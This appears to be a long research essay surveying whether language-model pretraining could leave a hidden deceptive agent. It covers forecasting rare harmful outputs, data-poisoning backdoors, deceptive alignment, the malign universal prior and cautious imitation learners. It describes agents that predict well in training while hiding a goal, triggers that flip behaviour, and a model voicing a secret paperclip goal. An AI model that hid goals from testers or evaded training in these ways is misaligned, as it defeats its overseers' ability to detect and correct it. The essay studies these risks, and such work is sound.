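In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of rare outputs directly. They note that a developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to receive billions. They therefore estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, a probability that can be tiny but still measurable, instead of recording only whether it did.

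They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the top 1 per cent of test queries have at least a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1 per cent have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The second group is ten times rarer, and its odds have half as many zeros. If that trend continues, the top 0.01 per cent have at least a 1 in 100 chance and the top 0.001 per cent at least a 1 in 10 chance. A developer could then expect about one query in 100,000 to be dangerous, even if none of the 1,000 test queries produced a bad answer.

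To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability of harmful answers from two Claude models and their pretrained versions. They fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample, then forecast the highest probability in a larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time.

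Jones and colleagues also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for acting as an assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that answers to these questions might not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. An inner agent that acted only when it recognised a real opportunity could break the second assumption. Its chance of acting might be practically zero on every test query and close to one on a real opportunity, so the test results would contain no trend to extrapolate.

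### Estimating the probability from inside the network

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate probabilities too small for a modest random sample to reveal. Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or Spanish words. For each kind, they chose 256 tokens that were the model's top prediction for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these frequencies on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

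One group of methods, called importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects for that selection. The other group examines the numbers inside the network on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to extreme values. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Wu and Hilton still think the second approach is worth developing, because a search can fail completely. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone could estimate how likely that code is by treating the codes as random. A search for the input that triggers a hidden agent could be similarly hopeless.

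Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, because the search found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer testing a real model wouldn't have.

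Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a very unlikely event by breaking it into a series of more likely ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with internal states typical of ordinary inputs and keeps those closest to producing the token. It then makes slightly altered copies of the states it kept and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

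These estimates were centred closer to the true values than those of Wu and Hilton's best method for extrapolating from internal states, which tended to overestimate the rarest events. But these estimates were more scattered, and Wu and Hilton's method scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. The true values were also uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurred only about four times in the 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency could easily be wrong by half.

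Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic that can't certify a model as safe. Some of the internal states it finds may not correspond to any possible text, and nobody has tested it on models of modern size. It also estimates the probability of a single token, whereas a harmful plan would probably involve many. They describe other work from 2026 that addresses parts of this problem. To estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed question, Angell and colleagues steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers and correct for the steering. Dorman and colleagues developed a way to sample rare complete passages.

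Wu and Hilton propose using such estimates to look for a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is in training. The tester would need a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to every situation the model might encounter after release. The tester would also need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a model could never meet it by accident, because otherwise an innocent model would have a small probability of catastrophe too.

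## Would gradient descent create or remove a deviation that costs so little?

Gradient descent can act on deviations far too small for anyone to detect in the average loss. Training would probably shrink a deviation that comes up thousands of times in the training text, but it has almost nothing to correct if the deviation comes up only a handful of times or never. This doesn't explain how an inner agent would get into the network, and researchers who have estimated the probability think pretraining alone is unlikely to produce one.

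### No threshold on the average loss

A network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax formula makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its score. The slope of the log loss with respect to a token's score is then the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token came next. The average slope is therefore q − p, where q is the model's probability for the token and p is the true probability, so training pushes against each error in proportion to its size.

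If an inner agent makes its chosen token 99.995 per cent likely at a point where people never write it, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is almost 1, the largest it can be. If the agent moves the probability of heads on a fair coin from 0.50 to 0.51, the slope for heads is 0.51 when the coin lands tails and −0.49 when it lands heads, which averages 0.01. This average push against the shift is a hundred times weaker and much smaller than the random variation between tosses, but its direction stays the same. Over about 2,500 tosses, it adds up to as much as the typical random variation in the total.

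This calculation doesn't depend on how much the deviation adds to the average loss. The training program averages the slopes over a batch of text, which may hold millions of tokens, so one occurrence of the deviation contributes very little to that step. But the program divides every other token's contribution by the same number, and most of those tokens add little to the slopes for the weights behind the deviation.

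Adding up the excess probability over the training text gives the total push against a token. This total is how many extra times, on average, the model would have written the token if it had chosen the next token at every point. Suppose the training text has 15 trillion tokens, nearly eleven times as many as DeepMind used for Chinchilla. A near-certain deviation then receives a total push of about 15 million if it occurs at one token in a million, 15,000 at one in a billion, and 15 at one in a trillion. A keyword with a constant chance of one in a trillion at every token also receives a push of 15. Moving the coin from 0.50 to 0.51 at one token in a thousand produces a push of 150 million.

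A simplified model illustrates the effect that this many occurrences could have. In this model, each occurrence lowers the score of the agent's token by 0.01 times the token's current probability, the token starts at a probability of 99.995 per cent, and no other training affects it.

| How often the deviation comes up | Occurrences in 15 trillion tokens | Chance of the agent's token after training |
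|---|---|---|
| 1 token in a million | 15 million | about 1 in 150,000 |
| 1 token in a billion | 15,000 | about 0.7 per cent |
| 1 token in a trillion | 15 | 99.99 per cent |

The first thousand or so occurrences reduce the token's probability to about 50 per cent. After that, the push weakens as the probability falls, so each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many occurrences. The step of 0.01 is an assumption. If it were ten times smaller, the agent's token would still have a probability of 21 per cent in the middle row. If it were ten times larger, the bottom row would hardly change.

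Unlike in this model, many weights in a real network contribute to each output, and training adjusts all of them. A correction could weaken the agent's goal. It could also change how the agent recognises a good opportunity, so that it no longer mistakes that kind of passage for one. The agent would then deviate less often in training while keeping its goal, and later corrections would be rarer. The count in the table is therefore a better guide to how fast training suppresses a deviation than to whether it removes the cause.

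If the agent's opportunities never arise in the training text, training doesn't correct it. In the thread under *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a commenter made the same point about an agent that would sacrifice a few tokens now to take over the world later. Training acts against that willingness only if the network repeatedly reaches a state in which the sacrifice looks worthwhile. The commenter therefore asked whether the network could tell that it was in training. The post's author answered that nothing would lead gradient descent to build such a check.

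### How rare a pattern can pretraining learn?

The best evidence on rare patterns comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds documents to the training text to plant a behaviour in the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish in response to a particular input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, while 100 were generally too few.

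The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest training run. That run therefore had about 260 billion tokens, and if each document contained the trigger once, the trigger appeared about once in a billion tokens. Gradient descent learned the pattern, although the documents would have raised the average loss by only 0.000016 nats per token even if the loss on each planted token had been ten nats higher than on an ordinary one.

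The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew, although the larger models trained on 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues also varied the density of planted documents in batches and the proportion of batches that contained any, but neither had much effect. The result fits the idea that the number of occurrences matters more than their share of the text.

If 250 documents were also enough in a text of 15 trillion tokens, pretraining could learn a pattern that appeared in one document per 60 billion tokens. A deviation at one token in a billion would occur 15,000 times in that text, which is 60 times as often. A deviation at one token in a trillion would occur only 15 times, well below the 100 documents that were generally too few.

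The comparison is imperfect, partly because each planted document contained many tokens and so gave a stronger training signal than a single wrong token would. The largest model tested was also much smaller than today's leading ones. Learning to write gibberish after a trigger may be easier than unlearning a goal that other parts of the network use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that a simple backdoor doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complicated policy.

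The recalibration test described earlier is the most relevant evidence on slight patterns. Recalibration produced only tiny gains for Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests that training had already corrected nearly all the consistent biases that simple adjustments could fix, though biases that appear only in particular contexts may remain.

The poisoning experiments also show how conditional behaviour can arise without any failure of prediction. The planted documents contain gibberish after the trigger, so a model that produces gibberish there is predicting its training text well. Gradient descent would build and maintain this behaviour. It wouldn't meet the definition of a deviation, but an attacker wouldn't need a deviation to make a model act strangely on a rare signal.

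### An agent that never deviates in training

The corrections described so far act only on an agent that loses accuracy. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent with another goal could predict well to survive training, like a paperclip maximiser that predicts tokens to avoid being destroyed. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

Cohen and Hutter argue that training would gradually remove such an agent even though it never makes a mistake. They reason that some part of the network, which they call the subimitator, must work out what a person would write. The agent, which they call the subagent, affects the output during training only by letting the subimitator's answer through. Since it always does so, training could replace the whole agent with a constant that lets every answer through, and the network would predict just as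 well.

They give two reasons to expect this replacement. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a constant is simpler than an agent. The agent's weights would also be more useful for something else, such as spotting exceptions or plausible alternatives to the subimitator's answer. The agent can't defend itself, because it can only approve or reject each answer. If it approves, training still updates its weights, and the update is very unlikely to be exactly zero. If it rejects the answer, the loss goes up and training corrects it.

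The agent might share its weights with the subimitator, in which case removing one could damage the other. Cohen and Hutter reply with an analogy. If a network learns to name the subject of an image and the artist of a piece of music, and then trains only on images, its weights gradually specialise in images and it loses the ability to recognise artists. They argue that weights used for both prediction and an unused decision should likewise specialise in prediction.

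*No, really, it predicts next tokens* also argues that training should remove surplus machinery. A commenter objected that a large network has plenty of spare neurons, and the author replied by asking whether anyone would expect part of a network to stay blank for that reason. Gradient descent adjusts every weight, so it should put idle ones to use.

The Chinchilla law gives a rough value for that work. At 70 billion weights, making a model 1 per cent larger lowers its loss by about 0.0003 nats per token. An agent that took up 1 per cent of the weights and did nothing useful would therefore raise the loss by about 0.0003 nats per token, nearly thirty times as much as a ten-nat deviation at one token in a million. If the agent took up only a millionth of the weights, or 70,000 of them, the increase would be about 0.00000003 nats per token, the same as from a ten-nat deviation at about three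 tokens in a billion.

But this figure compares models that developers trained separately, whereas gradient descent only follows the slope of the loss at the current weights. If the agent always answers with a firm yes, a small change to the weights behind that decision barely changes the output, so the slope on those weights is close to zero. The gradient then does little directly to remove or preserve the agent. Whether the agent survives depends on whether a small change could make the same weights slightly useful for prediction. Whether training wears away computation that it never exercises is still an open empirical question.

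Cohen and Hutter write that theirs is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built, and that they have more confidence in arguments that would hold for any design. Designs that reuse the same weights at several points in the calculation complicate their case, because the agent and the subimitator are then more likely to overlap. They claim only that the argument casts serious doubt on the idea that an agent could reliably protect itself from training.

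### Can training get stuck with a deviating model?

Carlsmith's notion of slack describes how strong the pressure of training is, but the direction of that pressure also matters. A model that predicts better without the agent may exist but be out of reach if every path of small improvements from the current model leads elsewhere. The current model may also be at a local minimum, where every small change increases its prediction error.

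The commenter who raised the spare neurons argued that a deviating model could be at such a point, because the same neurons might both do useful work and serve the agent. Suppose one weight strengthens a planning computation that lowers the loss by 0.1 nats at one token in a thousand, and the same computation produces a deviation that raises the loss by ten nats at one token in a billion. On average, the useful work lowers the loss by 0.0001 nats per token and the deviation raises it by 0.00000001, so training would strengthen the weight even though this makes the deviation worse.

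Training could still suppress the deviation through any other weight that affected the deviation but not the useful planning. To survive indefinitely, the agent would need the network to have no such weight among its billions, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. Surviving until the end of a training run is much easier, because the gradient against a rare deviation is small and the run is finite. The commenter also noted that gradient descent might eventually remove the behaviour but not have done so yet.

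The commenter gave an extreme example to show that a network could get stuck in principle. Suppose the network's weights implement a computer chip running a program under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Any small change would turn the program's output into nonsense, so gradient descent couldn't improve the program in small steps, even if it contained a part that nobody wants. The commenter didn't think a network would develop such encryption by itself.

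The post's author replied that the network would probably not be at an exact minimum, because it could begin memorising the cases where the program failed, but granted that a program plus its memorised corrections might be at one. The author also found some support for persistence in the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a few parts of a randomly initialised network happen to start close to something useful, and that training develops those parts while the others mostly learn not to interfere. A side computation could then last longer than it would if every part of the network were under equal pressure to contribute. The author therefore conceded that a hidden goal might persist once it existed.

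### A switch that misfires

An inner agent might not need new machinery. Hubinger and colleagues expect a pretrained model to contain machinery capable of long-term planning, because it has to predict people who plan, and they think gradient descent might fairly easily repurpose that machinery, especially during later reinforcement learning. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested more directly that although the planning machinery is complicated, the mechanism that turns it on is only a switch, and a single stray activation could turn it on in the wrong place by chance.

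The commenter pointed to adversarial examples, inputs that make a network give a badly wrong answer. Image recognisers have them even when nobody plants them, so the part of a language model that decides when to use goal-directed planning probably has them too. The post's author had first taken the phrase to mean deliberately planted triggers, which shouldn't appear by themselves. Addressing the ordinary meaning, the author replied that wrong outputs usually don't serve a goal, and that if an input did switch on planning machinery, the result would be one of the model's simulated characters appearing at the wrong time.

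Later evidence supports parts of both positions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss strings of apparent nonsense that make fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests, which other researchers had found through a search guided by the models' gradients. They think it implausible that the model treats the nonsense as a reason for its character to become more compliant. They suggest that the string corrupts the simulation, much as getting an author drunk would change how a character behaves. Some inputs therefore do flip a language model's behaviour, but in this interpretation the behaviour still comes from a character.

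Marks and colleagues also give an example of a character that a misfire might bring out. When they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that fine-tuning rewarded this goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar stories about misaligned AI. The network can thus already simulate the paperclip maximiser that the commenters imagined inside it.

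A character that appears at the wrong time doesn't fit the definition of an inner agent, since the goal belongs to the character rather than the model. It could still do the same damage if it planned well enough and the model's output reached the outside world. If the switch that selects the character misfires on one token in a billion of ordinary text, training corrects it thousands of times, but it never corrects a switch that misfires only on strings no one would write, such as those found by an automated search.

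### Would training produce a hidden goal?

Having enough loss slack to hide an agent doesn't cause one to appear. According to the LessWrong post, an agent that watches for opportunities is too elaborate to arise by luck, and there is no apparent way for its early stages to help prediction.

A commenter responded with a story about how gradient descent might create a hidden agent. In the story, the network runs two simulated characters at once, one on its left side and one on its right, with a switch to choose between their answers. One of the characters on the left is a paperclip maximiser pretending to be a language model. Because the left side has learned some patterns that the right side hasn't, the maximiser sometimes has the better answer, and training teaches it to answer in those cases. Over time it becomes a permanent feature, and the other characters move elsewhere. The commenter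 admitted that this was vague speculation, meant only to show that not knowing of a route doesn't prove that none exists.

The author replied that gradient descent would keep the paperclip maximiser's ability to tell when it knows the answer and remove its goal. This is a fair objection to the story, because the goal adds nothing beyond what the skill contributes. The objection is weaker if the skill and the goal developed together and no small change could separate them.

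Another exchange was about how many possible networks contain a hidden goal. The commenter argued that there are few ways to want to predict the next token but countless things a paperclip maximiser might want to make, so training is more likely to produce a network that wants one of those things. The author answered that far more networks do the required computation without a goal about the real world than with one. A network with the goal of making tokens predictable by rearranging the world, for instance, would also have to work out how each output would change the world and how that change would serve the goal. Neither side can count the networks, and even with a count we would not know which ones gradient descent reaches.

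### Does the loss determine what an inner planner wants?

The commenter who compared the network to an actor gave the most developed argument that a hidden goal would arise. The argument starts from the premise that a strong predictor must contain planning machinery. The commenter cited DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, whose network plays above 2,400 Elo, better than over 99 per cent of human players, even without its usual search program. Training on text rewards such internal reasoning because authors often think a lot between one word and the next.

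The commenter compared pretraining, which doesn't determine the planner's goal, to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who care about reputation, honour and kindness. On this view, a powerful planner has no separate "goal slot" that training can fill with the current character's goal. Its goals are whatever its useful habits happen to develop into.

The post's author thought such a planner would have no reason to care about anything beyond the next token, but called the argument "not airtight" because the planner would share a network with many simulated characters that do care about the world, and it could pick up their concerns.

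Cohen and Hutter object to an earlier step in the story. A deceptive agent has to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training change its own weights, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. They argue that nothing in imitation learning would lead an agent to these beliefs, because the agent never observes any effect of its outputs on the world.

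One argument depends on how a planner inside the network might picture its own choices. In the simpler picture, its choices affect the network's calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the other, its choices change the state of a physical computer and, through it, the rest of the world. A planner with either picture may know a great deal about the world, since it is helping to predict people who live in it. But the second picture also requires a rule connecting every choice the planner might make, including the ones it never makes, to events outside. The training text provides no evidence for that rule, because the next passage is the same whatever the network predicts. A planner that prefers simple explanations should therefore adopt the first picture, and an agent with that picture has no reason to pretend.

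This argument shows that prediction doesn't require a planner to believe that its outputs matter. It is less convincing as evidence that no such belief would form, because the training text contains a lot about how developers train language models and what happens when people use them. In a comment on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Jacob Pfau suggested that knowing its own situation should help a model more as developers clean their data more strictly. Evan Hubinger, the first author, agreed that such knowledge has some value in pretraining but thought it mattered less than in reinforcement learning, where the model acts directly on the world. He and his colleagues list several ways such knowledge could help, including working out how developers selected the text and predicting what other AI systems would write.

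Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining is unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, mainly because the prediction goal is simple. A network trained on a goal like "satisfy human preferences" has to learn a complicated target. A deceptive agent can avoid this by having a simple goal of its own and working out what its trainers want whenever it needs to. In next-token prediction, nearly all the difficulty lies in understanding the world, which a deceptive agent must do too. The goal of predicting is itself about as simple as any goal the agent could have.

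They add that pretraining is short-sighted, whereas a deceptive agent must care about the future enough to wait. They also identify a weakness in their main argument, which is that simplicity could favour the deceptive agent after all. A predictor needs some rule for what it is predicting when the text is unlike anything in training, and "do whatever gets you the most power" might be one of the shorter rules that produce good predictions.

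David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that training would not push an agent toward deception if the agent started with neither long-term goals nor an understanding that it is in training. The agent gains from deception only if it has both. Suppose the benefit of deception is proportional to a × b, where a is the strength of the long-term goals and b is the strength of the understanding. The slope with respect to a is then proportional to b, and the slope with respect to b is proportional to a. When a and b are both zero, so are both slopes, and training doesn't push either one up. Wheaton adds that slightly longer-term goals wouldn't help, because pretraining is so long that waiting would be worthwhile only to an agent that cared about the very distant future.

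The argument works if deception is the only use for the two properties. But Hubinger and colleagues' examples suggest that a model's understanding of its own situation can directly improve its predictions. Once b is above zero for that reason, the slope with respect to a is no longer zero. Long-term planning is also useful for predicting people, although using a plan to predict someone is different from adopting the plan's goal. Wheaton has shown that the two properties wouldn't increase each other from zero, but it's still unclear how far prediction alone would develop each one.

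### What probability do researchers give it?

Wheaton puts the chance of deceptive alignment at less than 1 per cent for AI systems that are powerful enough to transform society and trained in the usual way, including fine-tuning. The estimate isn't specific to pretraining, though Wheaton considers long-term goals and awareness of training very unlikely at that stage.

In a presentation in early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5 to 10 per cent chance that scaling up pretrained models would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment. He lowered this estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). His 2024 estimates for two dangers from reinforcement learning were higher, at 10 to 15 per cent and 20 to 25 per cent.

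Hubinger lowered the pretraining figure because he and his co-authors had predicted in 2023 that training purely for prediction would produce a predictor, not an agent, and this had held through a large increase in scale. That is good evidence against an agent that shows itself in ordinary use, but weaker evidence against one that acts on one token in a billion or only when an exceptional opportunity arises, since neither the loss figures nor ordinary testing would have revealed it. For the rarest deviations, his confidence must therefore rest mainly on the arguments about simplicity and short-sightedness.

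Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, similarly describe pretraining as producing a predictive model that can simulate many characters, and fine-tuning as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. They present two opposing pictures of what lies behind that character. In one, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. In the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims beyond simulating it accurately. They don't claim to know which picture is closer to the truth for finished AI assistants.

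Anthropic's summary, *The persona selection model*, raises the possibility that fine-tuning gives a model goals other than producing plausible text, and that longer and more intensive fine-tuning could make future models less like simulated characters. Both of these doubts concern what happens after pretraining. The evidence that Marks and colleagues survey also comes mostly from fine-tuned models, and it shows that these models reuse characters learned in pretraining. It doesn't test whether a pretrained network could contain a goal that almost never affects its output.

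## Can a learning method guarantee that no room is left?

Nobody has proved that gradient descent removes a hidden agent, but theorists have proved results about idealised learners that weigh many hypotheses at once. The best-known of these makes only a limited total error, even on an endless text, but it can still make a serious mistake at a bad moment. A more cautious learner avoids doing anything the person it imitates would never do, as long as one of its hypotheses describes that person exactly. Nobody knows how to build such a learner out of neural networks.

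### The total error of an ideal predictor

An ideal Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses. Each is a complete rule for giving probabilities to the next token, and each has a starting weight, called its prior. The weights add up to one, and the predictor's output is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. After each token, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that token, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

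Suppose that one hypothesis on the list, with a prior of w, is the true source of the text. Because the weighted average includes that hypothesis, the predictor gives any passage at least w times its true probability. Its log loss on the passage therefore exceeds that of the true source by at most ln(1/w), however long the passage is. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the same limit applies to the expected KL divergences at all tokens added together:

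KL₁ + KL₂ + KL₃ + … ≤ ln(1/w)

With a thousand equally weighted hypotheses, the total is at most 6.9 nats over all time.

In Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, the list contains every prediction rule a computer could follow. A rule's prior halves with each extra bit in the program that computes it. If the shortest program for the true source μ has K(μ) bits, the limit is K(μ) ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so it serves only as an ideal.

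Suppose that a program of a billion bits could generate text exactly as people do. The limit would then be 693 million nats, or about 0.00005 nats per token over a training text of 15 trillion tokens, which is 1,500 times less than the 0.07 nats estimated for the best open model. By the earlier bound on events that people never produce, such an event could still appear in up to about 4.5 per cent of this predictor's 1,000-token documents.

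### One error at the wrong moment

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, each with a prior of one half. One is the true source. The other makes identical predictions for the first trillion tokens. The text then reaches a question that the true source always answers "no", but the other hypothesis predicts "yes" with certainty.

Both weights stay at one half for the whole trillion tokens, because the two hypotheses predict equally well. At the question, the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.50. The text continues with "no", so the predictor's loss is 0.69 nats and the weight of the false hypothesis falls to zero. The limit on total error was ln 2, also 0.69 nats, so all the error the predictor will ever make falls on this one token.

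The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. A false hypothesis keeps its weight until it predicts worse than the truth. If someone made an irreversible decision based on the predictor's answer, they would have an even chance of acting on "yes", and the correction would come too late. If the false hypothesis had started with a weight of one in a million, the chance of acting on "yes" would be one in a million.

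Abram Demski argues more generally in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that a prior may be nearly ideal for prediction and still be a poor basis for decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary chooses when they happen. He also thinks a short piece of extra code might be able to turn any hypothesis into a treacherous version of itself. If the extra code took 20 bits, the treacherous version would start with about a millionth of the original's weight, and that ratio would hold until it acted.

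### Christiano's worry about the universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that under Solomonoff's prior, also known as the universal prior, a treacherous hypothesis might even have more weight than the true one.

Some very short programs simulate universes with simple laws. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later restatement, a very simple program is enough to simulate a universe that gives rise to agents with preferences. Intelligent beings in such a universe might suspect that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for part of their world to reproduce the data that person is trying to predict. A program that simulates their universe and reads off that part would predict well and gain weight. Once it had enough weight, the beings could insert a well-timed error into that part of their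 world, leading people in our world to build an AI that serves the beings' interests.

For this to work, the beings' program has to be short compared with the straightforward one. The straightforward program must specify the laws of our physics and where in the universe to find the data, such as the output of one particular camera. Christiano suggested that describing this location takes many bits, so a shorter program could exist.

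Suppose the beings' program were 100 bits shorter than the straightforward one. It would start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight, and each ten-nat error would divide that advantage by about 22,000. After six such errors, it would still have about 11,000 times the weight and would almost completely control the prediction at the seventh. The predictor's total error would stay within the K(μ) ln 2 limit throughout.

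Cohen and Hutter think the beings' program would be longer than one without them. The beings cannot observe our world, so they have to pick their target at random from some distribution over worlds worth manipulating. A program that samples directly from that distribution explains the data equally well and leaves out the beings. The beings also face the problem of location, since they have to hit on the right camera by luck. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about everything we have ever observed. They also note that Christiano considers his argument possibly rather than probably correct for the advanced AI that people will actually build.

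Christiano and Cohen also argued in the comments under Cohen's post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Cohen objected that the beings cannot discover which of their actions affect the program's output, because the output rules have no effect inside their world. In his example, the program has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each. That makes 3⁸⁰ combinations, so specifying the right one takes about 127 bits, and intelligence does not help the beings guess it.

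Christiano accepts the limit on guessing but does not think it defeats his argument. The beings could ignore the output rules they cannot influence and cover many of the others at once, for example by building vast numbers of cameras or running physics experiments at unprecedented energies. He thinks such channels together have more weight than one ordinary camera on Earth.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a post on LessWrong, questions another step, in which the beings would need to understand the predictor well enough to control it with much less computing power than the predictor itself uses. A commenter replied that algorithms for the same task very often differ that much in efficiency.

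No language model weighs every possible program, so the scenario doesn't describe pretraining. But the loophole it uses is in the total-error bound itself, which allows more error when the true hypothesis has less prior weight.

### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues close the loophole by changing how the learner uses its weights. Their imitator learns from a demonstrator, such as a person, in a world that never resets, so it can't practise first and start again after a disaster. Each hypothesis is a possible rule for how the demonstrator behaves. At every step, the imitator either chooses an action itself or asks the demonstrator to choose.

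The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each possible action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it. When the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

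In the example with two hypotheses, one assigns zero probability to "yes" and the other assigns zero probability to "no", so the imitator always asks. The false hypothesis can stop the imitator from acting alone, but it cannot make the imitator say "yes".

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator has about half a million hypotheses about how she chooses. At one point, the hypotheses it has kept assign one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator uses 0.11. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching what that client wants. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left.

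If the true hypothesis about the demonstrator has prior weight w, it stays among the kept hypotheses forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a thousandth of w makes this probability at least 99.9 per cent. While the true hypothesis is kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

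The imitator also has to ask less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected total of θ³ over all time is at most

s = A(24/w + 12)/α³

where A is the number of possible actions. Since the total is finite, θ cannot stay at any fixed level, such as 10 per cent, forever.

Their final theorem covers events that the demonstrator causes rarely rather than never. An action can be up to twice as likely as it would be with the demonstrator alone, because the imitator may choose it or may ask and receive it as the answer. Over many steps, these increases multiply. If an event would occur within t steps with probability a when the demonstrator acts throughout, the probability that it occurs under the imitator, with the true hypothesis among the kept ones, is at most

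t²s / [ln(t²s/(27a)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s)^(1/3)/(3a^(1/3)))]³

This limit falls to zero as a does, but extremely slowly. Suppose there are two possible actions, w is 1/1,000 and α is one in a million, so that s is about 5 × 10²². To guarantee that the event has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance over 1,000 steps, the value of a would have to be below about 10 to the power of minus 16 billion. So in practice, the theorem protects only against things that the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues call the heavy dependence on w a weakness, and suggest that watching the demonstrator first would usually raise the weight of the true hypothesis.

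All of this assumes realizability, meaning that one hypothesis on the list matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many contexts, since a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. The theorem on rare events also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way no matter who chose it.

Demski doubts that the assumption is realistic even for imitation. Even if a person's brain had only 100 neurons with ten settings each, a list would need 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses to be sure of including an exact copy. Without an exact match, a malign hypothesis may sometimes predict better than the best benign one and push it off the list. The theorem allows for false hypotheses that predict well by luck, but only if the true hypothesis is also on the list.

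The objection Demski considers closest to fatal is that, even if the assumption holds, a malign hypothesis can choose when the imitator asks for help. A self-driving car might stop to ask just when it has to swerve. Keeping the system somewhere safe until it finishes learning would not solve this, because nobody can calculate a useful limit on how long that would take.

### Would the guarantee carry over to neural networks?

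Cohen presented the algorithm online in February 2021 and debated its implications for real systems with Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. Cohen thought neural networks were a much harder case because they have no error bounds like those of a Bayesian predictor. He suggested that other designs with proper bounds, such as gated linear networks, might be safer building blocks.

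Hubinger objected that the proof describes a global search, in which the learner tracks the weight of each hypothesis in a large population. Gradient descent is a local search, which changes one network a little at a time. He thinks local search is so much more efficient that developers would prefer it however much computing power they had. If gradient descent ends with something like the single most probable hypothesis, there is no list of leading hypotheses to compare.

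Kosoy denied that there is a sharp divide. She expected any effective learning algorithm to have a good sample-complexity bound relative to some rich prior, meaning a limit on how much data it needs to predict well, and in that sense to approximate Bayesian prediction. Someone would still have to prove the bound for a particular algorithm and modify the algorithm to ask when it is unsure. She suggested that training several networks from different random starting points might produce something like a list of leading hypotheses.

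Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. The later measurements by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues support him for ordinary errors, most of which were common to all runs. If every run also produced the same hidden agent, the system would not ask for help when the agent acted.

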